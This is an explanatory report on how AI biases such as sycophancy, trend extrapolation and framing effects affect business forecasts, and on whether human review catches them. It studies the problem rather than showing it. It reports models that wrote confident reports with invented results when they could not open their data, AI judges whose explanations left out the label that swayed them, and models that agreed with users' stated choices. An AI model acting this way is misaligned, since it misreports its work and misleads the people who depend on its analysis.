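Later training can change how strongly these patterns appear. The finished model had more activity in vectors such as "gloomy" and "reflective", and less in "enthusiastic", than an earlier version trained only to predict text. It also responded more bluntly to excessive praise. A developer may therefore be able to train some flattery out of a model, even though it first learned about emotions from human writing.

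Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" because they influence behaviour in some of the ways that emotions do in people. They say this does not imply that the model has any subjective experience. The finding matters to the director because a model with no career or friendships can still contain patterns that push its answers towards flattery or harshness.

### Optimism and extrapolation in forecasts

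A model can also inherit human biases that affect its numbers even when the request contains no emotion. Chen and colleagues, whose research on share-price forecasts helped explain the Nvidia result, compared GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with people making the same kind of forecast.

The data came from 1,283 contests on the website Forcerank, where people had ranked ten stocks by their expected performance over the next week. GPT-4o ranked the same stocks using their returns from the previous 12 weeks, without being given their names.

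Both the people and GPT-4o gave recent returns the most weight. These returns tended to reverse, so GPT-4o's rankings were negatively associated with the returns that followed. Its mistakes differed in part from people's. People reacted more strongly to losses than to gains, while GPT-4o gave more weight to recent gains than people did.

Extrapolation is often reasonable in business, since a product that sold well last month will probably sell well this month. But GPT-4o also extended trends in simulated data where rises tended to be followed by falls. It extrapolated similarly when the researchers relabelled the stock returns as quarterly changes in cash flow. A manager therefore shouldn't assume GPT-4o has checked whether a trend is likely to continue.

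#### How optimistic were the forecasts?

In a second test, GPT-4o received ten years of monthly returns for each of 500 randomly selected cases and forecast the next month's return. Its forecasts averaged 2.0%, while past returns averaged 1.38% a month and the returns that followed averaged 1.12%. At 2.0% a month, $100 would grow to about $127 in a year, compared with $114 at 1.12%.

Part of the optimism came from GPT-4o's apparent tendency to avoid forecasting negative returns, but its higher forecasts were also too high.

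The researchers also asked GPT-4o for a range that should contain the actual return 80% of the time. Its ranges did so about 69% of the time. A fixed rule, simple enough to calculate in a spreadsheet, was better calibrated. It left out the highest and lowest tenths of past returns, and its ranges contained the actual return 78% of the time.

Chen and colleagues judge GPT-4o better calibrated than people in some respects, because earlier surveys found extreme overconfidence among company finance chiefs. The model's bias seems to have been smaller on this measure, but the comparison is indirect because the finance chiefs did not forecast the same 500 returns.

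The most effective prompt change was to have GPT-4o consider research on investors' tendency to extrapolate, then use it to write itself a better prompt. This reduced GPT-4o's own extrapolation by roughly 30%.

### Gains and losses

In 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people choose differently depending on whether equivalent options are described as gains or losses, which is called the framing effect. A classic test asks people to choose between two programmes for treating a disease, with the results stated as either lives saved or deaths.

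*Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence* (2023) reports that three chatbots also switched programmes when the wording changed, much as people do. One, Google's Bard, no longer did so after an update that year. The other tests are too old to show much about current models, and a model whose training text included this famous problem might avoid the mistake on that problem and still make it on others.

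Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, tested seven newer models, including GPT-5 (2025) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026), on 240 less familiar decisions about finance, health, careers and legal rights. Each decision had a 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% probability of success. One version stated the chance of succeeding, and another stated the matching chance of not succeeding. The models had to recommend the action, reject it or answer "uncertain".

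The recommendation changed in 32.4% of 6,644 comparisons. Full reversals between "yes" and "no" were rare, at 0.63%. In the most common change, the model was uncertain when given the chance of success but answered "no" when given the chance of failure.

Random variation can't easily explain this. The researchers gave three of the models the same wording several times, and the recommendations changed much less often than when the wording changed.

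Newer models were not consistently better. GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, changed its recommendation in 63.3% of comparisons, GPT-5 in 33.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 22.8%. But GPT-4.1-mini, which is smaller and slightly older than GPT-5, changed its recommendation in 29.2%.

The loss wording raised the models' risk ratings most when success was unlikely. At a 20% chance of success, the models rated the action 0.54 points riskier on a five-point scale after the loss wording, compared with 0.11 points at 80%. Wording might therefore matter most in cases like the director's product line, which has a 20% chance of recovery.

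This gives her analyst another way to soften the result. He could enter "a 20% chance of recovery" instead of "an 80% chance that the line will not recover". Both are accurate, but the model might answer "uncertain" to the first and "no" to the second. The director could then use the uncertain recommendation to justify another six months of funding.

A human adviser might have some reason to react to the wording, because the analyst may have mentioned failure because of doubts he hasn't stated. The adviser could justifiably ask about those doubts, but they would be weak grounds for changing the recommendation. *More or Less Wrong* (2025) reports that wording also causes errors in simple numerical comparisons, where the answer is always "more", "less" or "equal" and hints are irrelevant.

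Standardising how the request states probabilities seems to help. In a smaller test by Zhang and colleagues, this reduced the share of changed recommendations from 34.2% to 6.7%. A company could try something similar by always giving the chances of success and failure together.

The experiment didn't have people make the same decisions, so it can't show whether they would have changed their minds more or less often. The 32.4% figure combines finance with the other subjects. A model in a real company would also usually have more information than a short scenario provides.

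### Models that judge other work

Companies can also use models to compare proposals or check reports. These models may give different judgments when a question is worded negatively instead of positively. For example, a manager could ask whether a forecast is well supported or poorly supported. A consistent model that answered "yes" to one question would answer "no" to the other.

Balani and Panda describe a 2026 study by Hwang and colleagues that tested 14 AI judges with two wordings. Some were inconsistent in up to 66% of cases, reaching the same verdict under both wordings but giving contradictory reasons for it.

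A judge that answered "yes" or "no" at random would contradict itself half the time. If those were the only options, 66% would be worse than chance and would suggest that the judge tends to favour one answer. But 66% is the worst result, not the average, and Balani and Panda mention no comparison with people. A human reviewer who tends to agree with whatever a question suggests could make the same mistake.

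This finding also affects the evidence on sycophancy. Balani and Panda acknowledge that wording could have influenced their own AI judge's decisions.

Labels can influence AI judges too. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) tested this by having AI judges choose between two answers, one labeled as coming from an expert and the other from an unknown source. Swapping the labels changed how often the judges chose the first answer by 18 percentage points. With "human" in place of "expert", the difference was 7 points.

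Giving an expert's answer more weight can be sensible, since expertise is some evidence of quality. The larger problem is that the judges almost never mentioned the label in their explanations. If a manager asks a model to compare two forecasts and labels one as the strategy director's, the model may favour it and then explain its choice by citing only market data. The manager could not detect the label's influence from that explanation, but might detect it by repeating the comparison without the names.

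### When many managers use the same model

A bias can do more damage if everyone in a company shares it. Suppose five regions of equal size will each grow by 3%. Their managers forecast growth of −1%, 1%, 3%, 5% and 7%, so they are wrong by an average of 2.4 percentage points. But their errors cancel out, so the company's overall forecast of 3% is correct.

The company then gives all five managers the same AI tool, which extends a recent upward trend and forecasts 5% for every region. Each forecast is now wrong by only two points, so the managers are more accurate on average. But all the errors are in the same direction, so the company's overall forecast is two points too high.

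Using tools from different developers may not solve this. When Chen and colleagues repeated their forecasts of the overall US stock market with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.74 with GPT-4o's and showed almost the same extrapolation. Forecasts from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a newer model, had a correlation of 0.67 with GPT-4o's. If a manager checks one model's forecast against another's, agreement between them may mean only that both models extended the same trend.

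People share biases too, so real managers' errors would rarely cancel out as completely as in the example. On Forcerank, the average human forecast also gave too much weight to recent returns. Switching to a shared tool would do the most harm where managers had disagreed for good reasons, such as knowing different things about their own regions.

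## Does human review catch the errors?

Many companies manage the risk of AI errors by having a person approve the output. This improves accuracy only if reviewers correct more errors than they introduce, which depends partly on how accurate the tool already is.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a tool is right with probability p. A reviewer keeps a share k of its right outputs and replaces the others with wrong answers. She also fixes a share d of its wrong outputs. Then:

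final accuracy = pk + (1 − p)d

If a tool is right 85% of the time, and a reviewer keeps 95% of its right outputs and fixes 30% of its wrong ones, accuracy after review is 0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.8525, or 85.25%. Over 2,000 outputs, she fixes 90 of the 300 wrong ones but spoils 85 of the 1,700 right ones, a net gain of five right answers. A reviewer who keeps 98% of the right outputs and fixes 50% of the wrong ones raises accuracy to 90.8%, a net gain of 116.

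Review beats the tool alone when the fixes outnumber the spoiled answers:

(1 − p)d > p(1 − k)

Dividing both sides by 1 − p gives the share of errors that she has to fix:

d > p(1 − k) / (1 − p)

| Tool's accuracy | Errors to fix if she keeps 95% of right outputs | Errors to fix if she keeps 98% |
|---|---|---|
| **70%** | 12% | 5% |
| **85%** | 28% | 11% |
| **95%** | 95% | 38% |
| **98%** | Impossible | 98% |

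A reviewer who improves a mediocre tool's output can make a good tool's output worse by reviewing it the same way. If she keeps 95% of correct outputs and wrongly changes the rest, she can't improve the output of a tool that is more than about 95.2% accurate, even if she fixes every error.

The formula counts all mistakes equally. If missing an error does ten times as much harm as changing a right answer to a wrong one, the share of errors she must fix falls to a tenth of its earlier value, and reviewing the 95% accurate tool is worthwhile once she fixes 9.5% of its errors.

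A reviewer's d also depends on the type of error. The crowdworkers in Beck and colleagues' study caught 82% of simple slips but 31% of errors that required understanding the rules. With an 85% accurate tool and a k of 95%, the break-even d is 28%, which they would have exceeded easily on the simple slips but only just on the other errors.

### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the scores' standard deviation. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.23).

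People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better at the task than the AI (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

One set of experiments used an AI with 73% accuracy for two tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people with the AI 69%, which is less than the AI alone. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. In the formula, they have a higher k and d.

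Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, reviewed almost entirely different studies, of generative AI, and found the same pattern. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of the results included a test of the AI alone, and in those, people with AI did worse than whichever was better, the person alone or the AI alone (g = −0.35). Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduced the gap to −0.20.

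AI agents found the papers and extracted the figures for this newer analysis. The researchers checked 30 papers themselves at each stage, so some mistakes may remain. The averages also mix very different tasks and measures, including speed and creativity, and can't give the value of k or d for a finance department.

These results don't justify removing the reviewer everywhere. A company has to test its tool to learn whether the tool or the manager is better, and the answer may differ by type of forecast. A reviewer may also have information that the tool lacks, like the loan officers who used soft information to add profit.

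#### Dividing the work

A company can give the person and the tool different parts of the task instead of having the person redo the tool's judgement. In the 2026 analysis, experiments that divided the work had better results than those that didn't, whether the combination was compared with the person alone or with the better of the person and the tool. This comparison was exploratory, and the experiments may have differed in other ways. The 2024 analysis found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, too few to show an effect.

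For the product line, the sales team could supply facts about customers and distributors while the tool calculates the forecast. This takes little extra time, but somebody has to know whether the team or the tool is better at each part. Splitting the work this way also removes some checking, because a wrong figure from the sales team would go straight into the calculation.

### Writing down an estimate first

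Ziadeh and Knoche's survey gave limited support for having people form their own view before they see the AI's. Newer research on reading order helps explain why this might work.

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, showed 278 people four Amazon products, including a camera and a dog leash. Participants read the product description, then either an AI summary of customer reviews or the reviews themselves, then the other, and rated the product at each stage. The source they saw first anchored their opinion. Reviews could still change an opinion formed from the summary, but not the other way round.

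Participants said the reviews were more helpful, even though the summaries sometimes influenced them more. A manager may likewise believe she based her decision on the sales report when the AI summary she read first had more effect. Reading the report first would reduce the summary's influence. The experiment can't show whether this leads to better decisions, because participants' opinions of the dog leash couldn't be judged right or wrong.

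An AI's answer still influences people who have already made their own estimate. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment with pathologists, a statistical model of the final estimates gave a weight of 0.55 to the expert's own earlier estimate and 0.44 to the AI's. The experts moved towards the AI's figure whether or not this improved their answer. However, they had made their own estimates two weeks earlier, so the experiment is a weak test of whether writing down an estimate minutes before opening the tool would limit the AI's influence.

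Writing down an estimate takes a few minutes. The practice can fail because people also anchor on their own numbers, which would lead them to discount the tool's good advice as well as its bad. The director's first estimate may also be based on little more than hope.

Even so, the record is useful. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance when a person's first decision matches the AI's advice, because she may simply have agreed with it. A company that has only a manager's final approval can't tell whether she checked the forecast and agreed or never looked at it.

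### Interfaces that force deliberation

A cognitive forcing function is a design that makes people think before they can accept an answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three of them on 199 online workers, who looked at pictures of meals and chose a substitute for the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI correctly identified that ingredient three-quarters of the time.

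Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. With the forcing functions, participants had to click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first and then decide whether to change it.

| | Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Found the right ingredient overall |
|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | 49% | 42% |
| **Suggestion shown immediately** | 8% | 56% |
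| **Forcing function** | 27% | 57% |

The forcing functions more than tripled the share of errors that people fixed, but overall accuracy hardly changed. The formula shows why. With p at 0.75, the share of right suggestions that people kept must have been about:

suggestion shown immediately: k = (0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08) / 0.75 = 0.72

forcing function: k = (0.57 − 0.25 × 0.27) / 0.75 = 0.67

These values are approximate because the percentages are adjusted averages. They suggest that forcing people to think also made them reject more correct suggestions. Participants would have found the right ingredient 75% of the time by accepting every suggestion.

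Forcing functions therefore make the most sense where a missed error does much more harm than an unnecessary change. Participants also found the forcing designs more complex to use than the version that showed everything at once. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer having people decide first over making them wait 30 seconds.

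#### Questions about an AI's plan

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks that were closer to office work, such as analysing a long set of product reviews, along with an AI's plan and draft. Three of the five drafts contained planted errors. Before judging a draft, some participants had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

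People who identified assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts and people who answered what-if questions accepted the most, which was the only significant difference in over-reliance. Neither group differed significantly from people who had no questions, so the results don't fully support the abstract's claim that the assumptions exercise "most effectively reduced overreliance". The assumptions group also gave the most accurate feedback in the simple comparison, but after adjustment for individual differences and tasks, it had lower odds of accuracy than the group without questions.

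Participants found the what-if questions more helpful, but those who answered them accepted more faulty drafts. A company that chooses safeguards by asking managers which they prefer could pick the wrong one.

### Explanations

The evidence is mixed on whether AI explanations help reviewers find errors. In Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis, explanations made no significant difference. In their 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI that explained its answers. Language models may give more useful explanations than earlier systems did, or the studies with explanations may have differed in other ways. The 2026 paper does not report that explanations helped people working with AI outperform whichever of the two did better alone.

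Buçinca and colleagues' experiment can't settle the question, because every group with AI also saw an explanation.

An explanation probably helps reviewers catch errors to the extent that it makes the answer easy to check. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined cases in which AI hints helped or misled people. Hints helped when they made the right answer easy to verify, for example by narrowing a long text to one specific hypothesis. They failed when checking them would have taken more effort than the person's first answer had. The analysis was qualitative, so it suggests a reason for the pattern but doesn't prove it.

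For the director's forecast, a reader can check the statement "Sales to the three largest customers fell 30% after March (rows 48 to 50)" in a minute. Checking three paragraphs on consumer trends could take an afternoon, and most readers would accept or ignore them instead. The company spends almost nothing to produce either one.

An explanation can also leave out what influenced the answer, as the AI judges' explanations did when an "expert" label had swayed them.

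### Neutral questions

Asking a neutral question tackles the problem before the tool produces a slanted analysis. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) tested how wording affects agreement in 106 language models. Each model had to answer "yes" or "no" to questions about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat or which job to take. The test covered both options in each decision, so a model's preference for one of them cancelled out.

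Agreement was 24 percentage points higher on average when the user had already stated a choice ("I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?") than when the user asked the neutral question, "Is Luna the better choice?" It was higher in 105 of the 106 models.

Many newer models agreed less when the user ended with "right?" than when the user asked the neutral question, but the same models generally agreed more when the user stated a choice without "right?". GPT-5.6-Luna's agreement fell by 28 points with "right?" and rose by 48 with "I've settled on it". A manager who tested her company's tool only with "right?" could easily miss a tendency to agree with users' stated choices.

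Sounding unsure did not make models less likely to agree either. They agreed with "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" 27 points more often than with the version ending in "right?"

Agreement varied even among neutral questions. It averaged 48% for "Is Luna the better choice?", 31% when the question also mentioned the other cat name, and 71% for "Should I go with Luna?" The director might therefore get more agreement by asking "Should I keep this line?" than by asking a question that also mentions closure.

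The decisions had no right answers, and a forced "yes" or "no" is very different from a financial report. A refusal to choose also counted as not agreeing. The results show that a stated preference affects agreement, but they don't measure how often it would produce a wrong forecast.

Asking a neutral question takes no extra effort, and combining it with a request for honesty is sensible, since that reduced wrong conclusions in Balani and Panda's tests. A neutral question fails if the tool has stored notes about what the user wants, and it can't correct errors unrelated to those wishes, such as extending a sales trend too far.

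### Repeated independent runs

A company can also run the same analysis many times and look at all the answers. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) did this in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, using four models and three datasets. The first dataset came from the study in which 29 research teams analysed the same data and disagreed about whether football referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. The second came from an experiment on whether AI slows programmers down, and the third from surveys of American voters.

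The models analysed the data 4,946 times. Each run tested the same hypothesis and had to report the same kind of estimate, but the model chose how to clean the data, which variables to include and how to calculate uncertainty. Independent runs often reached opposite conclusions, even among analyses without serious flaws.

A single run therefore doesn't show how much the answer depends on the model's choices. If one forecast gives the product line a 20% chance of recovery, nine more might all fall between 17% and 23%, or they might range from 5% to 60%. The director should trust the 20% figure much less in the second case.

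Running a model several times and taking the majority verdict can also correct random mistakes. If each of five independent runs has a 70% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. But runs of the same model are rarely independent. If they all wrongly assume that a trend will continue, the majority verdict will be wrong too.

#### Choosing the best run

Repeated runs are cheap, which makes them easy to misuse. Suppose each run has a 10% chance of concluding that the product line will recover. The chance that at least one of 20 runs does so is:

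1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88

An analyst who wants to please the director can run the tool 20 times and send her the only favorable report. The director would see a competent analysis and no sign of the other 19. To prevent this, the company has to set the number of runs in advance and keep every result.

Repeating an analysis does not protect against a slanted request either. Bertran and colleagues gave the models instructions ranging from a sceptical one to one that told them to maximise the evidence for the hypothesis by any means. The share of analyses supporting the hypothesis differed between these extremes by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the data.

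The models reached their results through choices that looked ordinary. With the programming data, the slanted request led them to remove outliers more often. In a business forecast, the equivalent might be dropping the worst month of the year because a warehouse move had disrupted sales, which could be reasonable.

### Critics and auditors

A company could assign someone to look for faults in the tool's analysis. Bertran and colleagues tested a version of this with a separate AI auditor, which read the full record of each run, including the code, and scored the methods. To pass the screening, a run needed an acceptable verdict from the auditor and a complete set of results. Only 67% of the runs passed.

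The screening caught serious problems. In early trials, some models could not open the data files but still wrote confident reports with invented results. Others recited the published findings on referees from memory. The screening also excluded 57% of the runs with the most slanted request and 23% of those with a neutral one.

Even after this screening, gaps of 34 to 66 points remained. The auditor could remove bad analyses, but many slanted ones were defensible when read alone. A person who reviews one report at a time would have the same problem.

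The auditor may also have shared some of the models' blind spots. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was one of the four models doing the analysis and had the lowest share of runs excluded, though its work may simply have been better. Two of the researchers checked some of the auditor's decisions and found no major disagreements.

There is less evidence about human critics of AI analysis. Discussion with peers made managers' forecasts of Nvidia's share price more accurate, but nobody in those groups was assigned to object. A critic who has to find faults may also reject good work, as the model did when Balani and Panda asked it for harsh criticism. Such a critic may raise d in the formula but lowers k.

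A critic asked a narrow question, such as whether the verdict follows from the estimate, will probably do less damage than one told only to be tough. The review takes a colleague's time, and it fails if that colleague depends on the director for promotion.

### Reviewing the forecast for the product line

These safeguards address different errors, so the director's company could combine the best-supported ones. Nobody has tested the whole combination, but most of the safeguards in it are cheap.

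Before anyone opens the tool, the director reads the sales report and records her own estimate of the chance that the line will break even within two years, say 55%. She also records the minimum chance of recovery that would justify more funding. If another six months would cost $2 million and a recovered line would be worth $6 million, the company should continue only when the chance is above 2/6, or about 33%. If she set this threshold after seeing the forecast, she could choose one that the forecast already met.

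An analyst from another department sends the request from an account with no stored notes about the director. He asks for the chance that the line breaks even within 24 months and the chance that it doesn't, along with the spreadsheet rows that matter most. He leaves out who launched the line and what she hopes. He runs the request five times in separate sessions, a number the company chose beforehand, and gets 14%, 18%, 20%, 23% and 31%. All five are below the threshold, so the decision doesn't depend on which run he picks.

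A colleague in finance who does not report to the director first sees only the five estimates and the threshold. She concludes from them that the company should not continue the funding, and writes this down before reading the tool's summary. If the summary uses the phrase "meaningful recovery potential", she can see that the wording is more hopeful than the estimates justify. She also checks for errors that only someone who knows the business would notice.

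The director may still disagree and settle on 40%, which looks like a fair compromise between her original 55% and the tool's middle estimate of 20%. Her weight on the tool's estimate is then (40 − 55) / (20 − 55) = 0.43, but 40% is above the threshold, so she keeps her funding. She would have to move about 62% of the way to the tool's estimate before the decision changed. Her colleague should ask what information she has that the tool lacks. If a new distributor has just signed, the analyst can add that fact and run all five forecasts again.

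The company logs the director's first estimate, the exact request to the tool, the model version, every run, the final decision and her reasons for departing from the forecast. Once the outcome is known, it can score each estimate by its squared error, where lower is better. If the company keeps the line and it fails, the tool's 20% chance of success scores 0.20² = 0.04 and the director's 40% scores 0.40² = 0.16. One case proves very little, but the average over 50 forecasts would show whether managers' changes usually help. The company should calculate this average separately for welcome and unwelcome forecasts to detect selective checking.

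The log will always have gaps, because the company can score only the forecasts for projects that it kept.

The company could also let managers help set the weights in advance for tools they use every month, which may make unwelcome results easier to accept.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design AI systems classed as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on it, a tendency the Act calls automation bias. Article 26 requires companies that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

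Knowing that a system can be wrong is a weak safeguard on its own. Skitka's students knew that their aid could fail and the Greek teachers distrusted AI, yet both groups deferred to wrong advice. The Act's requirement that reviewers have the authority to overrule a system may do more, particularly for an employee who would otherwise need a manager's permission to disagree. But Article 14 does not set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

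The high-risk list includes AI that filters job applications or evaluates candidates, and AI that companies use to decide on promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks based on workers' behaviour or traits, or monitor and evaluate workers' performance. It also includes AI used for credit scoring of individuals, except to detect fraud, and for risk assessment and pricing in individuals' life and health insurance. Some tools that do only narrow preparatory work are exempt, unless they profile people.

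These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on this list, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. *The National Law Review* reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

A forecast of a product line's sales is not on the list, so Article 14 would not apply to the director's decision to keep or close the line. Article 14 would apply if she closed the line and used AI to help choose which of its employees to dismiss.
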